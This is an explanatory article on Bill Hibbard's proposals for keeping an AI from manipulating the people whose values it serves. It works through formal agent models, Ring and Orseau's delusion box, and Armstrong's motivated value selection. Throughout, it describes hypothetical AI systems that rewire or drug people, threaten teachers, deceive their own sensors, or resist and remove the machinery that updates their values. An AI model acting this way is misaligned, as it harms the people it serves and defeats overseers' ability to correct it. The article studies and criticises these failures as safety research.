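# Bill Hibbard's Proposal to Judge an AI's Actions by the Values People Hold When It Decides

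## How an AI could score better by changing people, 2001 to 2011

An artificial intelligence (AI) scored on how satisfied people are can raise its score by serving them better or by changing them so that they are easier to satisfy. Changing what people want so that the AI's score rises is called value manipulation. To prevent this, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that possible futures be judged by the values people hold at the moment the AI chooses. He reworked the proposal in a book in 2014 and 2015.

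Hibbard (2015) draws the problem as a cartoon in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. An AI earns a reward for work that helps a person. It then performs brain surgery on that person, after which it gets the reward whether it helps or not. Its designers told it to collect reward, so it is working as instructed when it uses surgery, a dependable way to do so.

Hibbard is an emeritus senior scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, where he worked at the Space Science and Engineering Center. He published his first piece on the ethics of AI in 2001, in his magazine column on computer visualisation.

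### The 2001 proposal

That first publication, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), had the problem shown in the cartoon. Hibbard distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Laws are ambiguous and need judges to apply them, and he did not like the thought of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He instead wanted to give machines built-in values that would act like emotions, reinforcing some behaviours and discouraging others as the machines learned.

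In Hibbard's design, engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into much more capable machines, to reinforce their behaviour positively when people are happy and negatively when people are unhappy. The capable machines could also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as values, along with measures such as health and wealth.

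Hibbard saw that a machine that maximised average happiness might learn behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore asked for something closer to a mother's love, which values each child and attends to those in need. He did not discuss what the machine might do to the people who stayed alive.

The best-known form of the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the risks of AI, who said the machine would end up tiling the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley-faces. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recalls that Hibbard sent an indignant reply. In that reply, a mailing-list message, Hibbard (2006) argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build recognisers more accurate than any human observer, which would not mistake a molecular picture for a happy person. He added that he had already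 moved on, and since 2004 had favoured recognisers that keep learning, reinforced by the agreement of the people they currently recognise.

This is a fair answer to the problem of counterfeits, but it doesn't address the possibility that the machine drugs people, because a perfect recogniser would correctly classify a drugged person as happy. The 2004 version may even be more vulnerable, since its standard of happiness depends on the agreement of people whom the machine can influence.

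*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers several attempts to fix the 2001 goal. A system with that goal would mostly build cheap animatronic figures that mimic positive emotion. If the designers insist on real humans, the system can drug those humans. If the designers forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly. Each fix rules out one method, and the system then looks for the next easiest, because the goal still counts signs of happiness and ignores everything else people care about.

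Hibbard later accepted this objection. Soares cites a September 2012 note by Hibbard titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", and in the book Hibbard concedes that his early design might lead an AI to alter humans so that they express more happiness.

### An agent as a pair of equations

Hibbard needed a mathematical model of an agent to show where such a design goes wrong and whether a repair works. He took it from research that Marcus Hutter began with AIXI, a formal definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI is optimal in a precise sense, but no computer can run it exactly.

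At each time step $t$, the agent sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns an observation $o_t$. The interaction history $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$ records all actions and observations through step $t$. The notation $ha$ means the history $h$ followed by a further action $a$, and $hao$ adds the resulting observation $o$.

Three more ingredients complete the agent:

- The environment model, $\rho$, is the agent's learned, probabilistic picture of the world. It supplies $\rho(o \mid ha)$, the probability of observing $o$ next if the agent does $a$ after history $h$.
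- The utility function, $u$, gives each history a number from 0 to 1.
- The discount, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later utility. Utility one step away counts for $\gamma$ of its face value, utility two steps away for $\gamma^2$, and so on.

The value $v$ of a history then comes from two equations that call on each other:

$$v(h) = u(h) + \gamma \max_{a \in A} v(ha)$$

$$v(ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(hao)$$

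Here $A$ is the set of possible actions and $O$ the set of possible observations. The first equation defines the value of a history as its current utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second defines the value of an action as the average value of the histories it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities under the model. Hibbard compares the calculation to a giant game of chess, in which the agent considers its moves, the world's responses, its next moves, and so on. The agent then takes the action with the highest $v(ha)$.

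To apply this to the cartoon with invented numbers, suppose honest help earns a utility of 0.6 at every step and the discount is 0.9. The total is 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6. Suppose surgery earns nothing on the first step and the full 1 on every step afterwards. That total is 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. The equations have no term for how the utility came about, so the agent picks the higher total and operates. Even if failed surgery would earn it nothing forever, the agent would operate as long as it put the chance of success above two in three.

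*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still uses the framework. It lists Hibbard's 2012 work among earlier suggestions for giving AIXI-like agents other utility functions, and defines a general class that covers them.

### Agents that deceive their own senses

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner ran wires into the reward centres of rats' brains and gave the rats a lever that switched on the current. In later experiments, rats chose the current over food to the point of starvation. People now use "wireheading" loosely for any agent that gets at its reward directly, which covers two failures that need different solutions. The agent may falsify what it observes, or it may observe accurately but alter the people who supply its reward.

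In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau formalized the case in which an agent falsifies its own observations. They placed a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. The box changes each observation before it reaches the agent, following a program that the agent writes as part of its action. They then asked which agents would use the box.

An agent that learns from reward can program the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it leaves a real box alone. Its expected reward per step is at least $P$ if it uses the box and at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$ if it doesn't. Using the box therefore gives more expected reward once $P$ exceeds $1/(2 - \bar r)$, which is about 71% when $\bar r$ is 0.6. Ring and Orseau assume that an agent that has explored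 its surroundings will become at least that sure the box is real.

Two other designs also manipulate their own observations. An agent whose goal is defined only by its observations feeds itself the ones that signal success. An agent that wants to predict its inputs correctly feeds itself an easily predicted sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to keep observing the world, because it prefers observations it did not expect and can learn little from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't claim to have proved them all.

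A knowledge-seeking AI is of little use to anyone who wants an AI to do a particular job, so Hibbard looked for a solution that would suit other goals. He found a clue in how he thought about his own dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He cared about the state of the dogs in his mental model of the world, and what he could see or hear at that moment mattered only as evidence.

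Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, turns this into a two-step recipe. The agent first infers a model from its history, choosing the program $q$ that best combines a good fit to the record with a short length. That program has internal states, which stand for things in the world, including things the agent cannot observe. The agent then computes utility from those states:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

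Each $z$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, $P(z \mid h, q)$ is its probability given the record, and $u_q(h, z)$ is the utility if $z$ is the true history. Designers cannot know in advance what model the agent will learn, so they write a specification for the agent to match against that model. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise".

Hibbard tested the recipe on a world with three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The variable $s$ becomes true if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise, except that one time in a hundred it takes the opposite value. The agent has two sensors, which show $s$ and $v$. It never sees $r$, but it earns 1 whenever one of its actions matches $r$ and 0 otherwise. Another action works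 as a delusion box, which makes the sensors show whatever the agent chooses.

Hibbard proves that this agent leaves the box alone. With false sensor readings it loses track of the sequence, and its guesses about $r$ become no better than a coin toss, worth 0.5 a step. The book puts its accuracy with accurate sensors at 0.99. By Hibbard's own equations it should be 1, because $r$ merely copies the $s$ that the agent saw one step earlier, and 0.99 is the value after a single step of blindness. The conclusion still holds with this correction, because even one step of self-deception leaves the agent worse off.

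The solution has limits, most of which Hibbard states himself. He demonstrates it on examples but does not prove it for a broad class of agents. It depends on the world being partly random, since an agent that had learned a fully predictable world would lose nothing if it stopped observing it. The specification may match nothing in the learned model, or more than one thing. The model may also be wrong, and an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer has a more serious problem than wireheading. Still, the argument is good for an agent that must keep observing an uncertain world to do well.

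### Agents that work on the people who judge them

Hutter had raised the other failure in his 2005 book on AIXI. A sufficiently intelligent agent that gets its rewards from human teachers may increase those rewards by psychologically manipulating or threatening the teachers. He thought any successful AI would bring this problem, not just AIXI, and he returned to it in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012).

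In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued more generally that agents that learn from reward will rearrange their environments to keep the reward coming, whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. If human users provide the reward, they are also part of the environment the agent can rearrange, and it may replace them with a mechanism that delivers reward more reliably.

Dewey proposed that the agent calculate utility itself, using a utility function it can keep learning, instead of pursuing an external reward signal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, says this change eliminates wireheading. But such an agent, it adds, could still have a motive to give humans a drug that makes the agent's job easier.

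Model-based utility functions leave the same gap. They reward the agent for knowing the true state of the world, which includes people, and for bringing about the states that its specification describes. Hibbard's 2011 paper lists human health, wealth and happiness among the things a specification might describe. Health is fairly safe from value manipulation, because changing how John Smith feels about an illness does not cure it. But if the agent operates on him so that he is contented with whatever he gets, the statement "John Smith is happy" becomes true in both the world and the model, and every further accurate observation confirms it. A defence against self-deception would not prevent this, because the agent has deceived neither itself nor anyone else.

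Soares describes the same incentive in a system that learns its operator's preferences and rates outcomes by them. If the system can affect the operator, making the operator's preferences easier to fulfil may rate very highly. He adds that a ban on affecting the operator would not solve this, because even a question asked to clear up an ambiguity affects the person who answers it.

Hibbard's reasoning about drugs comes close to an answer. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013) explains why he does not become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts that the drug would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he judges that future by what he cares about now. A model-based agent likewise uses its current utility function to judge possible changes to that function, and the 2011 paper proves that, under some usual assumptions, it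 will not choose to make them. But when its utility function depends on whether people are satisfied, the agent uses the responses those people would give in the future it is judging, after anything it has done to them.

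## The 2012 proposal to judge futures by people's present values

In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard described how an agent could judge possible futures by people's present responses to them. The agent could not ask real people about every possible future, so it asks simulated people in its environment model. This requires a good model of everyone, so the design begins with a safe way to get one.

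### A first agent that only learns

Hibbard doubts that people can write their own values down. He describes experiments in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces. The researchers sometimes secretly handed a man the photograph he had rejected, and many of the men explained why they had preferred it. Translation software also works better when it learns from large samples of real language than when it follows linguists' rules, and he expects learning to work better than written rules for values too. But only a very capable AI could learn human values accurately, and such an AI isn't safe until it has learned them.

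His answer is to split the job between two agents. The first watches people for a period its designers choose, reports a model, and does nothing else. Given the interaction history $h_m$, it picks the program

$$\lambda(h_m) = \arg\max_{q} P(h_m \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h_m \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ would produce the recorded observations, given the recorded actions. The factor $\rho(q) = 4^{-|q|}$ penalises length, so a program that is one bit longer scores higher only if it makes the record more than four times as probable. The search is finite because a program that lists the whole record fits it perfectly, so no program longer than that one can score higher.

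To learn how people respond to an AI, the first agent needs a record that includes an AI's actions, but it is not allowed to act. Separate AI systems of roughly human ability therefore act in its place. Each talks with only one person and not with the other systems, so none can build a model of society. Hibbard concedes that the architecture is "intrusive and manipulative", and thinks any superhuman AI is likely to be so.

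He then argues that the first agent has no reason to misreport. It maximises a quantity that depends only on the history and the candidate program, and the history is over before the agent reports, so a false report gains nothing. The agent also lacks the equations for predicting the effects of actions, so it never considers what people will do with its model.

The argument is sound for the formula as written. It shows that the agent will honestly report the most probable model given its record, though that model may still be bad if the record contains little data. The argument assumes that the stand-in systems are safe, and it does not cover a real program that could only approximate the search.

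### A second agent that asks simulated people

The second agent acts in the world, using the learned model $q_m$ to predict and rate the results. Its utility function needs some notation:

- $z'$ is one possible history of the model's internal states, running up to some future moment.
- $z_m$ is one that stops at the moment of decision.
- $h_d(z')$ is what person $d$ lives through in $z'$.
- $u_d(z')$ stands for $d$'s values at the end of $z'$.

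In a first version, the agent asks a simulation of each person $d$ in the set $D$ to rate recent experience from 0 to 1 at the end of each possible future. Parents or guardians answer for small children. The agent then averages the ratings over $D$. The designers don't have to understand how the model works, as long as the simulated people answer as the real ones would. Hibbard compares the limits of 0 and 1 to "one person, one vote", since nobody can add more than 1 to the total.

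This version still rewards the agent for changing the people who do the rating. Hibbard repairs it with one substitution:

$$u_d(z')(h_d(z')) \;\longrightarrow\; u_d(z_m)(h_d(z'))$$

On the left, the future $d$ rates the life $d$ will then be living. On the right, the present $d$ rates that same future life, as the decision-time rule requires.

### How a present person visits a simulated future

On the left-hand side, the person is already in the future and only has to answer a question. The right-hand side needs two copies of the model, one at the moment of decision, which contains the present $d$, and one at the end of $z'$. A visualisation program connects them so that the present $d$ can see and hear the future world and steer the view. The visualisation covers a short interval at the end of $z'$ and continues until $d$ answers with a number $w$ between 0 and 1.

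The model is probabilistic, so the same interview could go in different ways. The agent averages over them:

$$u_d(z_x)(h_d(z')) = \frac{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_x)\, w(z'')}{\sum_{z''} P(z'' \mid z_x)}$$

Each $z''$ is one course the interview might take that ends in an answer within a reasonable time. The book writes $z_x$ where the rule above has $z_m$, so that the moment of judging can be chosen separately. The agent cannot be certain of the exact state of the world at that moment, so it also averages over every $z_x$ consistent with the history $h_x$, which gives $u_d(h_x)$. Combining people and possible futures produces the three-argument utility function:

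$$u(h_m, h_x, h') = \sum_{z'} P(z' \mid h', q_m)\; \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} f\big(u_d(h_x)(h_d(z'))\big)$$

The agent learns its model from $h_m$, people do the judging as they are at $h_x$, and $h'$ is the history they judge. The function $f$ adjusts each rating before the agent takes the average. The decision-time rule is the case in which the judges are the people of the present, so that $h_x = h_m$:

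$$u(h_m, h') = u(h_m, h_m, h')$$

### Whose ratings count, and for how much

The designers draw up the list $D$ when they create the second agent, and people born later are not on it. Otherwise the agent could create people who are easy to please. If ten people rate their lives at 0.5 and the agent creates ninety more who rate everything at 1, the average rises to 0.95, but the original ten are no better off.

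Leaving the dead out of the average would also be dangerous. If two people give ratings of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the death of the second would raise it to 0.9. The book instead assigns a rating of 0 to anyone the model predicts will be dead at the time of judging, which lowers the average to 0.45. This provision matters mainly when people judge in the future, because under the decision-time rule the judges are alive, and someone who would die next year still rates that future today.

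The function $f$ comes from Hibbard's reading of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off. Hibbard considered using only the lowest rating in the population, but rejected this because the agent would then help only the least contented person, and a single inconsolable or dead person could leave it with nothing to improve. As a compromise, $f$ always rises, but less steeply at higher ratings. For example, if $f(x) = (3x - x^2)/2$, raising someone's rating from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 0.125 to the sum, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.065. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) called this adjustment "a hack", for lack of a good theory of how to combine people's values.

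### Cure the patient or rewire the patient

Suppose the agent looks after one sick person and has two options, with these invented ratings:

| Action | Rating by the later self | Rating by the present self |
|---|---|---|
| Cure the illness | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Rewire the patient to be pleased with anything | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the agent judges outcomes by the patient's later values, it rewires the patient, because rewiring scores 1.0 and curing the illness scores 0.7. If it uses the patient's values at the time of the decision, rewiring scores only 0.1 and the cure still scores 0.7, so the agent cures the illness.

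A third option is a cure that also makes the patient calmer and somewhat easier to please. The patient's present self likes the idea and rates it 0.8. Under the decision-time rule, the AI picks this option over the plain cure, even though it changes the patient's values.

In the first version, an action can raise the score by changing what the patient lives through or by changing the judge. The substitution removes the second way, since nothing the agent does later can alter $z_m$. This shows only that changed values no longer raise the score directly. A person's future values are still part of the future being judged, and the agent will change them whenever the present judges prefer the result.

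### Reasons to change people that remain

People would sometimes approve of having their values changed. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and a rule against every change of values would also forbid much education. The third option in the example may therefore be the right choice. But a bigot might welcome becoming more bigoted, and Hibbard's rule would count that approval in the same way. Hibbard left open how current people would value futures in which their values are changed, calling it "an interesting question" in 2019.

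The agent can also change people's minds as a means to something else that people want. Suppose 90 people out of 100 rate the present at 0.6 and would rate a future without political quarrels at 0.9. The other ten also rate the present at 0.6 but would rate that future at 0.1, because the agent would end the quarrels by altering their opinions. The average would rise from 0.6 to 0.82, so the agent does it. With the $f$ given above, the score still rises, from 0.72 to about 0.87. A more sharply curved $f$ would protect the ten, but Hibbard does not say how sharp the curve should be. He accepts that trusting the collective judgement of all humans is risky, and recalls that the Nazis came to power in a democracy.

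The tour of the future also has problems because it shows only a short interval at the end. A patient who visits a time ten years after the surgery may just meet a cheerful older self. The example's rating of 0.1 depends on the patient noticing what is wrong.

The rating also comes at the end of the tour, from a simulated person who has just taken it. If the future contains something persuasive enough, the judge's values may shift during the visit, and the rating will no longer quite reflect present values. This can happen without the agent designing a misleading tour, because searching an enormous number of futures for the highest-rated one favours those that impress visitors, whatever they are like to live in. If one future in a million looks wonderful but is dreadful, a search through a billion will find about a thousand of them.

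Hibbard grants that visualising a life is less accurate than living it, but he answers that people, taken together, will give low ratings to catastrophes they can see. This is reasonable, but it offers no protection from catastrophes they can't see.

Finally, the model may be wrong about what people would say. Hibbard assumes that it is accurate because he expects an AI with more than human ability to predict better than people do. He compares it to long-married couples who can finish each other's sentences. But couples learn this from years of ordinary life, while the agent would have to predict how people would rate worlds unlike anything in its record. Averaging over many people would cancel some errors, but not those the model makes about everyone. The search would also favour any future for which the model wrongly predicts high ratings.

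### Would such an agent ever cause human extinction?

Writers on AI risk worry about actions that serve almost any goal, such as seizing resources. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI built to compute the digits of pi destroys humanity to get more computing power. Hibbard claims that his second agent would not do this. He writes that "every sane human assigns nearly minimal value to human extinction", so the average across people must be nearly minimal too. Because the agent acts to raise its score, he concludes that no unintended action of this kind will cause extinction. He extends the reasoning to anything a large majority abhors.

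Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (artificial general intelligence), debated a stronger version, in which every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest possible value. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied AI safety, objected that most people think some fates are worse than death, and that some philosophers think extinction would be an improvement. He also doubted that anyone could specify "human" precisely enough, and pointed out that people would hate many futures without extinction, such as one in which everybody has been lobotomised. Hibbard replied that a powerful AI could offer suffering people better remedies than death, and that those philosophers did not express ordinary human values. But he weakened his claim from "maximally" negative to "nearly maximal", and said he had no proof of a solution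 to the technical problem.

In a later survey, reported in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. This suggests that "every sane human" is too strong. The average rating of extinction could still be low. If the 78% rated it 0 and the other 22% rated it 1, the highest possible rating, the average would be 0.22.

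Trade-offs under risk are a bigger problem for the claim. The agent multiplies ratings by probabilities, and few actions have only one possible result. Suppose people rate a safe future at $s$, a better but risky one at $b$, and extinction at 0. The agent takes the risk whenever the probability $p$ of extinction satisfies

$$p < 1 - \frac{s}{b}$$

With $s = 0.6$ and $b = 0.9$, the agent accepts any risk of extinction below one in three. Applying the $f$ above lowers the limit to about 24%, which is still worryingly high. The agent accepts such risks even though everyone in this example gives extinction the lowest possible rating.

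People could prevent this through their ratings. If they rated the safe future at 0.999 and the better one at 1, the agent would accept a risk of no more than one in a thousand. But the simulated people are asked to rate outcomes, not to choose between gambles. Someone who casually gives today's world 0.6 may not realize that this rating allows the agent to risk everyone's life.

In a survey, Schubert and colleagues asked Britons to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction worst. Of those who did, only 23% thought the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead. Suppose people's ratings followed this pattern, with 0.7 for no catastrophe, 0.2 for 80% dead and 0 for extinction. The agent would then accept up to a 71% chance of extinction to avoid a catastrophe that was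 certain to kill 80%.

Economists face the same trade-off when they ask how much risk AI's benefits could justify. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs economic growth against the chance of extinction. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, Jones finds that large gains can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If utility has a ceiling and extra consumption soon adds little, the acceptable risk is much lower. Hibbard's scale also has a ceiling, but the example above shows that this isn't enough to keep the acceptable risk low unless the ratings are already close to the ceiling.

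In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the interests of people who already exist, much as Hibbard's fixed list does. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting, because those people will otherwise die. Under Hibbard's rule, later generations matter only as far as people on the list care about them.

The extinction argument rules out an action that the agent expects with certainty to end in extinction, provided it has a better-rated alternative, but not actions that only risk extinction. Hibbard wrote of the second agent, "I cannot offer a proof" that it avoids all unintended behaviours. In the book, he rated the prospects of ever proving the ethical properties of his full design as "very low", partly because any real system would have to approximate its equations.

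## The 2014 and 2015 revision for people whose values change

People's values change over the decades that an AI might run. An AI that learned those values only once would go on serving them long after people had moved on. Hibbard thought people would come to regard this as a catastrophe, and asked whether anyone would want today's world run by the prejudices of past centuries. He expected people to keep changing as they grew richer, better educated and more intelligent. In the book, the AI therefore relearns its environment model and people's values periodically, perhaps at every time step, in a process called value updating.

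The list of people whose ratings count also goes out of date. Hibbard suggests that the people already on it could decide by consensus whom to add, including new kinds of beings, but he doesn't include this in the equations.

Wei Dai had already described a problem with goals that change in this way. *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem* (Dai, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI that tries to satisfy the preferences of everyone who ever exists. Such an AI might kill everyone and create new people who are easier to satisfy. Dai's alternative is to count only the people who exist when the AI decides, which is close to the rule Hibbard proposed two years later. But people are born and die, so the AI's goal keeps changing. The AI can achieve its current goal better by rewriting itself to serve today's people for ever.

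For example, suppose today's people rate world A at 0.8 and world B at 0.3, and the next generation will rate them the other way round. If the AI keeps updating, it will eventually build B, which is worth 0.3 by its current values. It therefore stops updating and builds A, which is worth 0.8.

Dai doubted that a utilitarian would want the whole future to depend on whoever was alive at one arbitrary moment. A reader of Dai's post replied that only a badly programmed AI would freeze its goal. A goal that changes over time and a frozen copy are different functions, so an AI that had the changing goal would have no reason to prefer the copy. The reply is right, but it requires an AI that plans with the changing goal, and the agents described so far plan with their current utility function.

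### Why an ideal agent keeps its old values

In his proof that an ideal agent would not choose to change its utility function, Hibbard lets the agent choose its own successor. After history $h$, an agent $\pi$ returns both an action $a'$ and the agent $\pi'$ that will make the next decision:

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha') \quad \text{where } \langle a', \pi' \rangle = \pi(h)$$

$$v(\pi, ha) = \sum_{o \in O} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v(\pi, hao)$$

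The best agent, $\pi^*$, always picks the pair of action and successor with the highest value. According to Proposition 8.1 in the book, it always picks itself as the successor.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that after some history a different successor $\pi'$ would do strictly better than $\pi^*$. Then $\pi'$ must do strictly better after at least one possible next observation. But after that observation, $\pi^*$ chooses the best of all available pairs, including the one $\pi'$ would choose, so $\pi'$ can't do better.

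Hibbard assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through its observations, that the agent has enough computing power to solve the equations exactly, and that it replaces itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) later returned to the subject in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

The proposition doesn't rule out value updating, because updating is part of the agent's definition and not an action it chooses. But it does show why an agent might resist updating. If the agent would never choose a new utility function but its designers have arranged to give it one, it has a motive to remove the arrangement.

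Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, uses the term "motivated value selection" for an agent steering the process that is meant to set its future values. In his example, an agent can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It considers two theories of what is good equally likely, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can also ask its programmers which theory is right.

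If the agent doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, with an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it will follow the answer, which leads to either one cake or three deaths. Its present divided values put these at 0.5 and 1.5, so asking has an expected value of only 1, the average of the two. The agent therefore doesn't ask.

An easy fix is to have the agent judge what it does after the answer by the values that answer would give it. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But if it already knows that the programmers will say "cake", asking is worth 1 and staying ignorant is still worth 1.5, so it again avoids the question. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would instead scheme to get the answer "cake".

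Armstrong's first solution requires an agent that can predict its future values to hold them already. He admits it isn't clear how to build such an agent. His second solution compensates the agent for each change. Suppose it expects a score of 6 if it keeps its old utility function and 9 under the new one. At the switch, the designers subtract 9 and add 6, so the agent expects 6 either way and has no reason to prevent or hasten the change. However, it also has no reason to preserve the machinery that updates its values, and would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

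Hibbard saw motivated value selection as one case of a wider problem, which he described in a 2015 interview with MIRI, *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, as that of adding "special" actions to an agent that maximises utility. If those actions don't themselves raise utility, the agent may remove them. His solution was to include the updating in what the agent learns to value.

### An agent that learns from its own record

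Hibbard had first designed the self-modeling agent to judge upgrades to its own computing power. An agent can't work out what it would decide with more computing power than it has, but it can learn from the results of past upgrades. An email by Hibbard (2015) quotes an example from Benja Fallenstein, another AI safety researcher. If an agent's average score has risen after every hardware upgrade, even a crude model can predict that another upgrade will raise it again.

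The self-modeling agent therefore goes back over its interaction history and scores each past action by what followed. It learns a model that relates actions to scores, and then takes the action with the highest predicted score. At time $t$, the score of the action taken at step $i$ is

$$pv_t(i, l, k) = \frac{1}{1 - \gamma^{\,t-i+1}} \sum_{j=i}^{t} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, u(h_l, h_k, h_j)$$

Here $u$ is the three-argument utility function. Its model is learned from $h_l$, and people as they are at $h_k$ judge the history $h_j$. The fraction in front puts long and short records on the same scale, so with a discount of 0.9, a steady rating of 0.6 gives a score of 6 however many steps the record covers. In the book, Hibbard also rounds each score to one of a finite set of numbers.

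Hibbard then had to choose the dates $l$ and $k$, and he found a dilemma.

Hibbard could use people's values at one fixed date to score every action in the record, and move the date forward from time to time. The agent would then see no connection between its actions and changes in people's values, so it would not learn to manipulate those values. But it would plan as if the date would never move, which would give it a reason to stop the date from moving.

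Hibbard could also let the date move through the record, scoring each action by the values people held just before it, so that $l = k = i-1$. The agent would then learn a procedure that already includes value updating. But if the agent has made people easier to please, they will give high scores to whatever it does next, so Hibbard concludes that the agent again has an incentive to change them.

Under the formulas, this incentive is less direct than he suggests. Changing people at step $i$ raises the scores of later steps, but not the score of step $i$ itself, because the judges are the people who existed just before it. The agent picks each action by that action's predicted score, so with a perfect model it would gain nothing from changing its future judges. With a rough model, though, the agent may wrongly learn that persuasion itself scores well. If the record contains long campaigns of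 persuasion, the later steps of each campaign will have high scores because the earlier steps had already won people over.

### Three conditions on actions

Hibbard chose the moving date and added a test for actions that make people easier to please. Write $s$ for step $i-1$, the last one before the action. The test compares two scores for the action:

$$\delta(n) = pv_t(i, s, n) - pv_t(i, s, s)$$

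The two terms rate the same histories with the same environment model. In the second term, the judges are people just before the action at step $i$. In the first, they are people at some later step $n$, after the action. If $\delta$ is positive, the later people are more pleased with the same events, and Hibbard attributes the increase to the action. The designers then choose one of three conditions for the action to meet:

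- Condition 1: $\delta(n) \le 0$ for every $n$ from $i$ to $t$.
- Condition 2: $\sum_{n=i}^{t} \delta(n) \le 0$.
- Condition 3: $\sum_{n=i}^{t} (n-i+1)\, \delta(n) \le 0$.

An action that meets the chosen condition keeps the score $pv_t(i, s, s)$. An action that fails gets 0, the lowest possible score.

Any action that meets Condition 1 also meets the other two. Conditions 2 and 3 can disagree with each other, as two invented cases show:

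| δ at the three steps | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0, +0.2 | Fails: +0.2 is above 0 | Passes: the sum is −0.1 | Fails: −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = +0.3 |
| +0.3, 0, −0.2 | Fails: +0.3 is above 0 | Fails: the sum is +0.1 | Passes: 0.3 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.3 |

In the first case, people are harder to please initially but easier by the third step. Condition 3 gives later steps more weight, so it is better at detecting a slow change that lasts. In the second case, people are briefly delighted with the results and then come to dislike them. Condition 3 allows this, even though a manipulator may need only a short burst of enthusiasm.

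Hibbard describes Condition 3 as a limit on the slope of a straight line fitted to the values of $\delta$. This is correct only if the line must start from zero just before the action, which is reasonable because $\delta$ is zero there by definition. He doesn't say which condition designers should choose. Condition 1 is the safest against manipulation but very sensitive to noise. If $\delta$ were random and equally likely to be positive or negative at each step, a harmless action would pass ten steps in a row only about one time in a thousand.

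Hibbard added the conditions after he had invented the self-modeling agent. His 2014 conference paper, *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, uses an ordinary utility function and has no test for changes in people. His January 2015 workshop paper, *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, uses the term "reward generator corruption" for what this account calls value manipulation. The book sets out all three conditions.

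### Testing the conditions

The conditions matter most for changes that people would accept. The decision-time rule already stops the AI from rewiring the patient, but it favours the cure that also makes the patient calmer, which the patient rates at 0.8 beforehand. Under the revision, if the calmer patient would rate the same life at 0.9, $\delta$ is positive, the calming cure scores 0, and the AI chooses the plain cure even though the patient wanted the calming one.

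The problems that follow are inferences from the formulas, not objections that Hibbard raises.

Education can fail the conditions in the same way. Suppose an AI teaches the people of a town to understand music and then puts on concerts. Before the lessons, they would have rated a life with these concerts at 0.6, and afterwards they rate it at 0.8. The lessons fail all three conditions, even though everyone may be glad of them. Hibbard names education and the reduction of poverty as major causes of changing values, and hopes AI will bring about both.

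The difference $\delta$ also compares people after an action with people before it, rather than with what they would have been without it. Suppose people are slowly becoming easier to please for reasons of their own, so that $\delta$ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 over three steps. Every action taken just before this change fails every condition, even if it had nothing to do with the change. If people are becoming harder to please, the AI can manipulate them as long as its effect doesn't exceed the trend.

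Ordinary deaths create such a trend, because the dead stay in the average with a rating of 0. If everyone rates life at 0.6 and 5% of them die, the average falls to 0.57. The AI could then manipulate the survivors into rating the same life at 0.63 without pushing the average back above 0.6. The people who judge beforehand would still object to deaths that the AI caused, but people also die from other causes.

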